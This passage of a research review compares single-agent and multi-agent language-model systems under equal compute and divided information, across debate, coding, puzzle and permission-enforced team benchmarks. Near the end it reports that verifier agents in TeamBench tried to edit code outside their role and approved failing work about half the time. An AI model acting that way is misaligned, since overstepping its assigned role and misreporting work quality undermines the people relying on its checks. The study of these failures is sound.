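"The same compute" can refer to tokens, calls, turns or money, and systems matched on one of these may differ greatly on another. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five agents that debated for three rounds made 15 calls. They also read one another's messages, so they used as many tokens as about 22 independent answers. On 250 exam questions, with a small open-weight model, the debate scored 56.7%. A vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1% with nearly 30% fewer tokens. The difference is within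 the margin of error, but the results suggest that debate is unlikely to be more than 3.5 points better. All five debaters settled on the same wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

A simple model in the same paper shows how discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *a*, and an agent with the right answer abandons it with probability *b*. If a fraction *p* of the agents is right, the round changes that fraction by

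(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

Discussion lowers accuracy whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 30% and *b* = 10%, it helps agents that are right less than 75% of the time and harms those that are right more often. Agents that start at 90% accuracy fall to 84% after one round, even though each is three times as likely to correct a mistake as to abandon a right answer. Real agents probably switch more readily when more of their peers disagree with them, but the model does not include this effect.

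### 260 configurations on six benchmarks

The largest controlled comparison is *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature Machine Intelligence* version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. It compares a single agent with four team layouts (independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid), using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark.

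Every layout had the same tools and task prompts. To equalise compute, Kim and colleagues capped the total number of iterations, so each team member got fewer turns than a single agent. The table gives average scores across models, with the difference from the single agent in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Weakest team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (a junior analyst's work) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised (+28.2) | about 55%, independent (+20) |
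| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across many web pages) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised (+2.9) | about 21%, independent (−11) |
| WorkBench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised (+3.5) | about 56%, independent (−7) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent (+0.6) | 27.8%, centralised (−6.6) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid (−1.1) | 44.4%, independent (−7.8) |
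| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid (−22.2) | 17.0%, independent (−39.8) |

Teams scored an average of 0.3% lower than single agents, in relative terms, across all benchmarks and layouts. That average combines a large gain on one benchmark, a large loss on another, and four benchmarks where the best team scored within about 4 points of the single agent.

A task from PlanCraft shows where the loss comes from. A single agent needs three turns to craft a diorite wall. It looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into a two-by-three pattern on the crafting grid, and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, and a third to craft the wall. Only the crafting needed its own agent, because the recipe takes one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. The team still used part of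 its fixed budget to assign these jobs and report back, which left less for the crafting.

Finance Agent tasks are easier to divide. A single agent analysing a merger searched the news, then the company's regulatory filings, then further sources one at a time, without covering enough of them. In the centralised team, one agent took news and regulation, another took the filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. Each could start without the others' results, and the orchestrator combined their findings. Kim and colleagues also rated each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1. Finance Agent scored 0.41 and PlanCraft 0.42, so the difference between them is probably due to how independent the subtasks are rather than how complex the task is.

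The independent layout did worst on five of the six benchmarks, but this is weak evidence against repeated attempts. The program joined the agents' outputs without voting on or checking them, so a correct answer had no advantage over a wrong one.

All the agents in a team also had the same tools, so the results don't show how much performance is lost by restricting what a component may see or do. Kim and colleagues did run a preliminary test of teams that mixed different models. On BrowseComp-Plus, centralised mixed teams scored on average 12.6 points below teams using only the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2.0 points higher. Part of the loss in the centralised teams presumably comes from simply including weaker models.

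### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues looked for a rule that predicts when a team will help, and found that the single agent's own score was the best guide. They fitted a regression in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*z*

where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the single agent's score exceeds the average. The effect is zero at *z* = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Above that, more agents tend to lower performance. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the threshold gave the right prediction for 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark, or 15 out of 16.

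One likely reason is that when a single agent is already strong, a team has few mistakes to correct and is more likely to change right answers to wrong ones, as in the model of debate above. If the pattern is general, dividing a task will reduce performance more as models improve, because single agents will score above 45% on more tasks. The theory of context degradation led to a similar prediction for a different reason.

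The 45% threshold is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even with the other coefficient fixed, that range puts the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding, but the coefficient that passed both of their stricter tests is the one for the single agent's score by itself, which mainly shows that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team. The coefficient that produces the threshold, −0.236, was only suggestive after they corrected for testing many predictors.

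Chance may also explain some of the pattern. The study used only 20 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so the typical margin of error for one model in one layout is 20 points. If a single agent scores above the threshold by luck, a team with the same ability will usually score lower.

The threshold also doesn't predict the size of the effect. Single agents scored almost the same on Terminal-Bench and Finance Agent, yet the best team beat them by 0.6 points on Terminal-Bench and 28.2 on Finance Agent. On WorkBench, where single agents scored well above 45%, decentralised teams still did slightly better. In the journal version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems right.

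The full regression picked the best layout for 87% of the configurations held back from the fit. It predicts actual scores less well, explaining about 37% of their variation (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler regression that uses only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add little. These figures don't measure how well the regressions would predict results on a new kind of task, since all the configurations come from the same six benchmarks.

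The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their makers have since replaced. The researchers gave every layout the same prompts without tuning them for any. This makes differences in performance easier to attribute to the layout, but it may understate what a carefully built team can do.

### Overheads and the 17-fold figure

Teams took many more turns than single agents. Kim and colleagues define coordination overhead as the extra turns relative to a single agent.

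| Layout | Average turns | Overhead | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. A curve fitted to these averages predicts about 69 turns for a team of six, so as a team grows under a fixed budget, each agent soon has very little left for the task itself.

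These figures suggest that the study may not have fully equalised compute. Kim and colleagues write that all layouts had the same budget of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. They also report that single agents had roughly three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centralised teams, at almost the same success rate. Both can be true only if the teams used many more tokens outside that budget, for example to read one another's messages. In that case, the PlanCraft results, if anything, understate the teams' losses, because the teams did worse despite using more tokens. Some of the gain on Finance Agent, however, may come from the additional tokens.

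The last column of the table estimates, from the tokens in the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause. Its figure of 17 for independent agents is the study's most quoted number, and people often take it to mean that these agents make 17 times as many errors as a single agent. That is impossible here, because single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks on average and so failed on 53.4%, and 17 times that would be far more than 100%. Kim and colleagues separately put the ratio of teams' failed tasks to single agents' at about 1.1 to 1.3. For independent teams, which succeeded on 37.0% of tasks, it is 63.0 / 53.4, or about 1.2.

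The log-based estimate may still reflect differences between the layouts, since it is lowest where an orchestrator checks the workers' results before using them. But it had no significant effect on performance by itself once the regression controlled for the other measurements, so the 17-fold figure is a poor guide to how a system will perform.

### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela controlled compute differently, by capping the number of tokens a model could use for reasoning before it answered. They used two sets of questions that require combining several facts, such as where a company's founder was born. They tested four models, two open-weight and two from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, and gave the agents no tools.

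The single agent got the whole budget for one call, while each team divided it among its agents. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into ordered steps, workers each did one step in turn, and a final agent combined the results. In another team, workers did separate subtasks in parallel. The team with roles had a fact extractor, a sceptic and two solvers. In the debate, two agents answered and then criticised each other, and in the ensemble, several agents answered and a judge chose among the answers. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over all models and both sets of questions.

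| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

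The single agent has the highest average at every budget of 500 tokens or more. The teams lead at 100 tokens mostly because of the Gemini models, and Tran and Kiela found that the token limits set through Google's interface were unreliable for those models. Neither design does much useful reasoning with so few tokens.

The gap depends on the token budget. At 1,000 tokens the best team is 3 points behind the single agent, but at 10,000 the single agent and the team with roles differ by only 0.3 points. Defenders of teams can therefore object that a ceiling of 10,000 tokens is too low. The single agent barely improves after 2,000 tokens, while the ensemble gains almost 9 points between 1,000 and 10,000, so a larger budget might put the ensemble ahead. Anchan and Sen would also predict this if the errors that all the copies share are rarer than those that remain after unlimited thinking.

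The data partly supports this objection. With the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a budget of 5,000 tokens, debate beat the single agent on the harder set of questions by 47.0% to 41.9%. However, the single agent reached 45.5% when the prompt asked it to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering, which closed most of the gap. The ensemble's average also rose by less than a point when the budget increased from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens.

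Raising the token limit may not lead to more thinking. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash usually wrote fewer than 300, about half as many as the sequential team. When Tran and Kiela removed the limit for several Gemini models, the single agent usually still performed slightly better than the sequential team. But sequential teams were the weakest design at high budgets, so this test doesn't show how well an ensemble or a debate could perform with 100,000 tokens.

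Even where the single agent is better overall, the two designs fail on different questions. On 1,175 questions at 1,000 tokens with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent got 124 right that the sequential team missed, and the team got 72 right that the single agent missed. The team considered about twice as many people, places and organisations in its reasoning, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent never reached and sometimes led it away from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the team had written down the right answer but left it out of its final response. Always choosing the right design for each question would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent alone.

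Tran and Kiela then tested their prediction that teams catch up when a single agent can't use its context well. Using one model and a budget of 1,000 tokens, they damaged the text the agents worked from. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team was clearly better when they replaced 70%. Replacing tokens with a mask symbol gave a similar reversal. When they deleted tokens instead, the single agent kept a small lead even at the highest level of deletion. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, it stayed ahead at every level.

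The reversal supports the theory, but it occurred under unusual conditions. Real agents rarely read text in which most words are random. More often, their contexts fill up with relevant material mixed with distractions, which most resembles the test where the single agent kept its lead. The distractions in this experiment were fairly short, so the result may not apply to an agent that has been working for hours.

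### Automated teams and an expert design

A single agent could win these comparisons because the teams are badly designed. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six frameworks that design a team automatically, either separately for each question or in advance using practice problems. It compared them with a single model that answered five times and took a majority vote. The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on graduate-level science questions, very hard mathematics, software bugs and web research.

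The vote generally matched or beat the generated teams, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The unequal budgets strengthen this result, since the single model had the smaller budget. In the audit by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the teams from this study averaged 0.7 points below a single answer and 4.1 points below the vote. The main exception was mathematics, where GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained substantially from some frameworks.

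Jwalapuram and colleagues examined the generated teams and found that many amounted to repeated sampling. In one framework, which is supposed to benefit from diverse experts, GPT-5 agents agreed unanimously from the start in more than 90% of cases. Replacing its experts with identical general assistants raised accuracy from 53.4% to 54.4%. Another framework searched for the best workflow by trial and error, and half of its 14 final designs ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. In a third, a verifier chose among candidate answers from successive rounds of search, but it picked one from the later rounds less than 15% of the time. Those rounds used as much compute as the others and rarely affected the result.

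The researchers then built a task that should suit a team. Each problem gives 30 days of share prices for several companies and several investors' purchases and sales. The question is which investor could have reached a given profit or loss first, or last. Answering it requires finding the right prices in a long table, working out each investor's position, calculating the share price that would meet the target, and finding the dates when the share reached that price. The work for each investor can be done separately.

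On 588 of these problems, the vote with GPT-5 scored 57.0%. The best automated framework added 6.0 points at about twice the cost. A hand-designed team reached 96.5% at about the same cost as the vote. In this team, one agent turns the problem into a structured description. An ordinary Python program then starts a separate chain of agents for each investor, in which one agent extracts the relevant prices and another does the calculation using only those prices. The program then compares the investors and picks the winner.

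This is the strongest result for splitting work among agents in any of these experiments. As in a safety-minded design, the calculating agent sees only a short extract. This restriction does not hurt performance because the designers, unlike those of the travel assistant, knew in advance exactly what the calculation needs.

But the 39.5-point gain combines the effect of splitting with that of the Python program, which coordinates the work and never makes an error in the final comparison. Jwalapuram and colleagues did not separate the two effects. A single agent that could write and run its own code might also do far better than 57%.

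The gain also depended on the model. The same design raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 26.1% to 36.1% but did not improve GPT-4o's, which kept making retrieval and arithmetic mistakes however the system was structured. This qualifies the idea that teams help weak agents most, because a team can improve on a low single-agent score only if the model can do the subtasks. GPT-5 could apparently do nearly all of them and failed mainly when it had to do them together.

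### Tests on more tasks and newer models

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared six published team designs with the same single agent in a framework called BenchAgent. All ran on GPT-4.1 with the same tools and step limits, but not the same number of tokens. Across ten benchmarks, the single agent averaged 76.65%. EvoAgent, which revises its agents' prompts as it runs, reached 79.70% with 27% more tokens. The other five teams were between 1.7 and 8.8 points behind, including one that used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent.

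About two thirds of EvoAgent's extra correct answers came from a single benchmark of reasoning puzzles, and using it on competition mathematics lowered accuracy from 48.9% to 36.7%. On a further set of 165 research tasks, EvoAgent scored slightly below the single agent, while another team, Jarvis, scored 46.7% to the single agent's 37.6%. Jarvis used fewer tokens than the single agent, so extra compute can't explain its lead. But when the model was the open-weight Qwen3-32B, every team scored below the single agent on the same tasks. A team that beats a single agent on one benchmark, or with one model, therefore won't necessarily do so on another.

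Fu and colleagues also tracked how answers changed within one team, ChatEval, on 371 school-level mathematics problems. The team turned 36 initially correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only 6. The final response sometimes left out a correct answer that was still in the agents' messages.

*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the most recent models of any of these comparisons and tests them on proving theorems from 2026 research papers in theoretical computer science. It compares four workflows on GPT-5.5, each with the same allowance of model calls. In the workflow closest to a single agent, a prover and a verifier pass the whole proof back and forth in one shared history. The other three divide the theorem into intermediate claims. One divides it once at the start, another searches a tree of possible divisions, and the last keeps revising a plan of the whole proof.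 The table shows the share of 398 theorems for which other model calls accepted the proof as correct.

| Workflow | Proved in one run | Proved in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of the whole proof | 15.1% | 21.1% |
| One division into claims | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| Tree search over divisions | 19.3% | 24.1% |
| Revised plan of the whole proof | 18.1% | 25.4% |

Dividing the theorem raised the score by 3 to 4 points in a single run. This fits the pattern that Kim and colleagues found, since the starting score is far below 45% and a proof divides naturally into lemmas. The revised plan did best over five runs, but it used more than twice as many tokens as the tree search for the same number of calls, averaging about 69 million tokens read and written per run compared with about 31 million.

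Yang and colleagues also compared discussion with repeated attempts on newer models. For all eight versions of GPT and Claude Opus that they tested, one discussion of ten rounds proved more theorems than ten independent attempts, even though they counted a theorem as proved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the discussion proved 18.8% of the theorems and the ten attempts proved 13.8%. With Claude Fable 5, the ten attempts did better, proving 14.6% at high effort compared with 9.3% for the discussion. The discussions needed extra calls for the verifier, so the compute was not fully equal.

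The results for GPT and Opus are the opposite of those for debates about exam questions, where discussion did worse than a vote. This is probably because a verifier can point to a specific gap in a proof. A wrong prover would then be much more likely to improve than a right one would be to get worse, so *a* would be much larger than *b* in the model of debate above. Agents that debate a multiple-choice question can often offer one another only a different opinion.

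Teams don't always use more tokens than single agents. *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026) compared the two on supply-chain questions. The single agent used about four times as many tokens as the team because its prompt had to include the instructions for every role at every step. The team did slightly worse than the single agent with reasoning models and slightly better with other models. Comparing only thinking tokens would overlook the single agent's disadvantage of needing longer instructions.

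*The More the Better?* (Liu, October 2026) reports an experiment that compares dividing a job among agents with repeating it. Models checked credit memos against six requirements, with either one agent checking all six in one call or three agents checking two each. On the three models whose single agent missed some defects, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of the defects that came with an explanation, but it also raised more false alarms. On the two Claude models, running the single agent three times and flagging anything it flagged at least once gave a better balance of catches and false alarms than the team did, though Liu describes this comparison as exploratory. The team raised fewer false alarms on those two models when each agent could also see the requirements the others were checking, which suggests that some of the false alarms came from missing information.

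## Experiments that divide the information between agents

In most of the experiments above, every agent had the same tools and could read the same material. Other researchers start with a task that one agent can solve when it sees all the facts, then split the facts between two or more agents so that they have to share what they know. The drop in performance shows how much the agents lose when each sees only some of the facts.

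### The split maze

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) established the design for these experiments in *The Collaboration Gap*, using a six-by-six text maze. They made two copies and hid about half the squares in each, so that the copies together showed the whole maze. Each of two agents received one copy, and the pair could talk for up to 50 turns. They had to agree on every move but had no instructions for describing squares or directions. A separate model extracted the agreed route from the conversation, and a program checked it against the real maze.

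The researchers tested 32 models in three conditions: one agent had the full maze, one agent had both half-hidden copies, or two instances of the same model had one copy each. The second condition was needed because combining two partial maps takes work even for a single agent. About a third of the models did significantly worse with two partial maps than with the full one. Nearly all of them did even worse when the maps were split between two agents, including models that almost always solved the full maze alone.

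Some pairs failed because of a simple misunderstanding. In one run, two instances of Grok 3 described squares by coordinates, but one put the row first and the other put the column first. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the second agent had no early sign of the problem.

Stronger models tended to settle such conventions first. OpenAI's o3 opened by defining a coordinate system, stating its position and asking for the information it lacked, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini explained only the symbols on the map. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, the pair scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the performance of pairs of weaker models.

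Davidson and colleagues left the conventions open because they wanted to study agents that different companies build separately. A developer who designs both components can fix the coordinate system in advance, so the loss in such a system is probably smaller than in the maze experiment.

### The collaboration tax on 32 tasks

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended the design to 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models, with 50 runs for each combination of puzzle, model and condition. They define the tax as

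(score of one agent with all the facts) − (score of two agents with part of the facts each)

In one puzzle, the agents must schedule events, and each agent knows the availability of half the participants. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column averages relative losses, so it differs slightly from the loss calculated from the other columns.

| Kind of puzzle | One agent, all the facts | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each | Relative loss |
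|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (routes through mazes and street maps) | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 44% |
| Relational (family trees, networks) | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 24% |
| Constraints (schedules, seating plans) | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 15% |

The loss averaged 28% across all the puzzles. A single agent that received both partial views kept 93% to 97% of its full-information score, so merging the views is fairly easy for one model. Between 80% and 86% of the loss appeared only when two agents had to merge the views through conversation.

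Lack of compute doesn't explain the loss. The pair could exchange up to 50 messages, while the single agent wrote one answer and revised it once. Only 4% of completed conversations reached the limit, and excluding them changes the average loss by less than a percentage point.

The performance loss from dividing the information between two agents fell steadily as models became more capable. The weakest models lost about half of their score, while GPT-5 lost 6% (from 0.994 alone to 0.932 in a pair) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 8% (from 0.945 to 0.869). On the constraint puzzles, Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher in pairs than alone.

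A system may also use a cheaper model for some of its components. Two instances of the small GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.352. GPT-4.1-nano paired with GPT-5 scored 0.706 when GPT-5 sent the first message and 0.756 when GPT-4.1-nano did. Both scores are above 0.642, the midpoint between the scores of the two same-model pairs, but about 20 points below the score of two GPT-5 instances. Having the stronger model send the first message didn't help here, unlike in the maze experiment with o3.

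### How the conversations fail

Sun and colleagues sorted 700 descriptions of failed runs and found four recurring problems, which an invented exchange in the travel assistant can illustrate. Suppose the mail and search components can exchange messages freely. The mail component writes that the traveller can land any time before eight on Friday, although no email gives that limit. The search component finds a flight that lands at 19:40 and recommends it without asking whether she has plans for the evening or first listing what the two components know between them. The mail component agrees without checking the inbox again, where her sister wrote that dinner starts at seven.

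The exchange contains four problems: an ungrounded claim, an unasked question, a failure to merge the two views, and an unchecked answer. At least two of these were present in 67% of the failed conversations. About 13% had none, so the scheme doesn't cover every failure.

Capable models made these mistakes too. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped the rows and columns of its street map and reported walls where there were none. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls. In another run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked a square as a wall on a combined map, proposed a route through that square in the same message, and ended the conversation before its partner could check.

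The researchers then added four instructions to the prompt. Agents had to cite a source for every claim, ask their partner a specific question in their second message, list the facts from both views before proposing an answer, and not finish until their partner had redone the work. Together, these recovered 38% of the tax (±14 percentage points). The first three alone recovered only 10%. Conversations with all four instructions had fewer turns but 43% more text.

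The recovery may be smaller than this. Sun and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.079 in one place and 0.037 in another, over nearly the same puzzles. The pairs in this test also started from 0.402, well below the average of about 0.62 for all 11 models, so the researchers seem to have tested mostly weaker models. The prompt might help a pair like GPT-5's less, because it has little left to recover.

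### Teams of up to 100 agents

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, studied larger teams by dividing the input of 30 programming problems among 2 to 100 agents and comparing each team with one agent that had all the data. The problems have three levels of difficulty. On the easiest, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a result from each of the others. The middle level includes running totals, where each agent mainly needs its neighbour's result. The hardest includes sorting a list, where any agent may need data from any other. The table gives success rates for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, with the relative loss in brackets.

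| Agents | Easiest: single agent → team | Middle: single agent → team | Hardest: single agent → team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% → 82.0% (15%) | 90.0% → 62.0% (31%) | 80.0% → 41.0% (49%) |
| 10 | 76.7% → 51.3% (33%) | 73.3% → 22.0% (70%) | 60.0% → 9.0% (85%) |
| 50 | 33.3% → 18.0% (46%) | 30.0% → 6.0% (80%) | 26.7% → 0% (100%) |
| 100 | 20.0% → 10.0% (50%) | 13.3% → 5.0% (62%) | 10.0% → 0% (100%) |

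The relative losses with 50 agents look large partly because the single agent also scored low. On the hardest problems, a team of two lost 39 percentage points and a team of 50 lost 27.

The single agent got worse because the amount of data grew with the size of the team. In Anchan and Sen's model, this kind of context degradation favours splitting the work between agents, but here it never did, presumably because each additional agent also added messages to send and combine.

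The scoring is stricter than most real uses would require, since a company that wants a sorted list needs only one correct copy. A team's success rate is the share of its agents that submit the right answer, so a team gets a perfect score only if every agent ends up with the full result.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather information well but fail to combine it, though their own analysis of failures only partly supports this. In 37% of the runs they examined, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others, and in one case an agent had contacted only 28 of 100. In 29%, agents had all the data and still calculated the wrong result. The study covered three open-weight models, whose average success rates ranged from 8% to 37%, so today's strongest models might do much better.

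### Agents that share a codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents add different features to the same open-source project. Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, but the two can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent adds both features.

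| Model | One agent | Two agents | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 27% |

These rates come from the counts of completed tasks. Single agents completed 1,039 in total and pairs completed 558, a loss of 46%. The paper's abstract gives the average loss as 30%, which doesn't match the counts, and an appendix gives 41% after adjusting for difficulty.

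Letting agents message each other didn't raise the success rate. GPT-5 pairs scored 27.9% whether or not they could communicate, and agents used up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages did help agents avoid editing the same lines. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicting edits 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, but changes that don't conflict can still fail to work together.

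In one task, two agents each had to add an option to the same function. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about which lines each would edit. One agent correctly planned for its option to be off by default, but the other reported that this option was on by default, and neither noticed the contradiction.

Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs closely. In 42% of them, an agent acted as if its partner had never described its plans. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, and in the remaining 26%, the agents failed to share information or answer questions.

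On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be expected if each extra agent added a feature, because more features would have to work. But if features succeeded independently, this would have lowered the success rate with four agents only to about 47%.

The loss may be due more to how the pair worked than to dividing the job. No agent inspects the merged program before the tests run, although most developers would include that step. *Relic* (2026) reports results for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 47 of the tasks. A single agent completed 26 and an ordinary pair completed 13, so the pair still completed only half as many with the stronger model. A more structured pair, with one agent responsible for each feature, completed 28. The difference between 28 and 26 could easily be chance, but the structured pair avoided the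 large loss.

Assigning the work in advance helped in another coding experiment, reported in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026). Teams of up to five agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, completed 20 small programming jobs in a shared set of files. Any agent could have done the whole job alone, so the experiment mainly tested whether a team would be faster.

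The possible gain depends on how many of the jobs can run at the same time. If a share *p* of the work can be divided among *s* agents, a rule called Amdahl's law limits the speedup to

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Five agents can work at most 3.6 times as fast as one when 90% of the work can be divided among them, and at most 1.2 times as fast when only 20% can. Real teams generally achieved smaller speedups than these limits.

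The median team was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent when the researchers assigned the jobs, but only 0.88 times as fast when the agents chose their own. Agents in self-organised teams overwrote one another's files and started jobs that depended on unfinished ones. These teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned jobs. However, teams with assigned jobs spent longer waiting for their slowest member.

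The comparison favours assigned teams because the researchers divided the work themselves. An orchestrator would have to work out how to divide it, which uses tokens and may introduce mistakes. On jobs that mostly had to run in sequence, assigned teams used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished 1.13 times as fast.

### Forced and optional division

These results seem to conflict with those of the compute-matched experiments. In the puzzles, stronger models lost less when they had to work in pairs. But Kim, Gu and colleagues found that teams help less once a single agent scores above about 45%, which suggests that stronger models gain less from working in teams.

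When dividing the information is optional, the result depends on whether a team corrects more mistakes than it adds through poor coordination. When researchers force the division on a task that a single agent nearly always solves, there are few mistakes to correct, so the result mostly reflects coordination failures.

The failures a team corrects and the failures it adds can both shrink as models improve. Suppose a weak model succeeds alone on 40% of tasks, and a team of such models corrects failures on 25% of tasks but adds failures on 15%. The team is 10 points ahead. If a strong model succeeds alone on 90%, and its team corrects 3% and adds 5%, the team is 2 points behind, even though coordination adds only a third as many failures as before.

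Safety restrictions resemble forced division. If a developer keeps the mail component away from the payment card, the system can't give it access even when that would make a task easier. The puzzle experiments therefore offer the relevant comparison, between a single agent that sees everything and components that have to communicate. If the puzzles are a guide, this part of the performance loss from safety restrictions will shrink as models improve. The coding results are less encouraging, since GPT-5 lost a larger share of its successes than the weakest model did, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost half when it worked in an ordinary pair.

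*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real security boundary by using the operating system to enforce the division, so no single component can plan, execute and verify the work. The planner reads the full requirements but can't edit anything. The executor edits and runs the code but sees only a brief. The verifier reads the requirements and the executor's evidence, then accepts or rejects the work.

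On 90 tasks, the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 37.8% with the information divided between agents and 35.6% alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20.0 points from the division, while GPT-5.4 Mini lost 4.4. In a larger test with Gemini 3 Flash, the team averaged half a point more than the single agent, a difference that could be due to chance. The team was 15.7 points ahead on the fifth of tasks where the single agent had scored lowest, and 7 to 10 points behind on the three fifths where it had scored highest. As with the 45% threshold, some of that pattern is probably due to chance.

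These losses are much smaller than those in the puzzles. One likely reason is that the planner has all the requirements and knows what they are for, so it has a good idea of what the executor needs. In the maze, each agent has facts whose importance depends on a map it can't see.

*TeamBench* also compares enforcing agents' roles through permissions with only assigning those roles in prompts. The success rates were statistically indistinguishable over 400 runs, though a test of that size could miss a modest difference. Enforcement reduced the verifier's attempts to edit code from 256 to 72. When verifiers gave a verdict on work that failed the tests, they approved it 49% of the time. Removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points.

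### When the messages are restricted too

The agents in all these experiments could write anything in their messages. In the puzzles, an agent could even have copied everything it saw into a message, so better communication could in principle have removed almost all of the loss. If a security rule forbids agents from sharing some of their information, even a perfect model can't pass it on, so some of the loss may remain.

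*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing et al., 2026) compares sending a proposed action with sending a probability, for agents that can send only very short messages. Suppose Alice's evidence makes her 70% confident that the answer is yes, and Bob's evidence lowers this to 55%. Alice has a second fact, which she can interpret only if she knows what Bob saw, and which would lower the probability to 45%. If Bob sends "55%", she can work out what he saw and change the answer to no, but she can't if he sends only "yes". In the paper's version of this problem, agents that exchange only actions choose wrongly in a quarter of cases where agents that exchange exact probabilities would choose correctly.

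Language models didn't always get this benefit. In the split maze, pairs that wrote down probabilities often did no better than pairs that sent only a proposed move, because the probabilities were unreliable. Statistically correcting the probabilities before passing them on improved performance for every tested model. This correction requires past cases with known answers.

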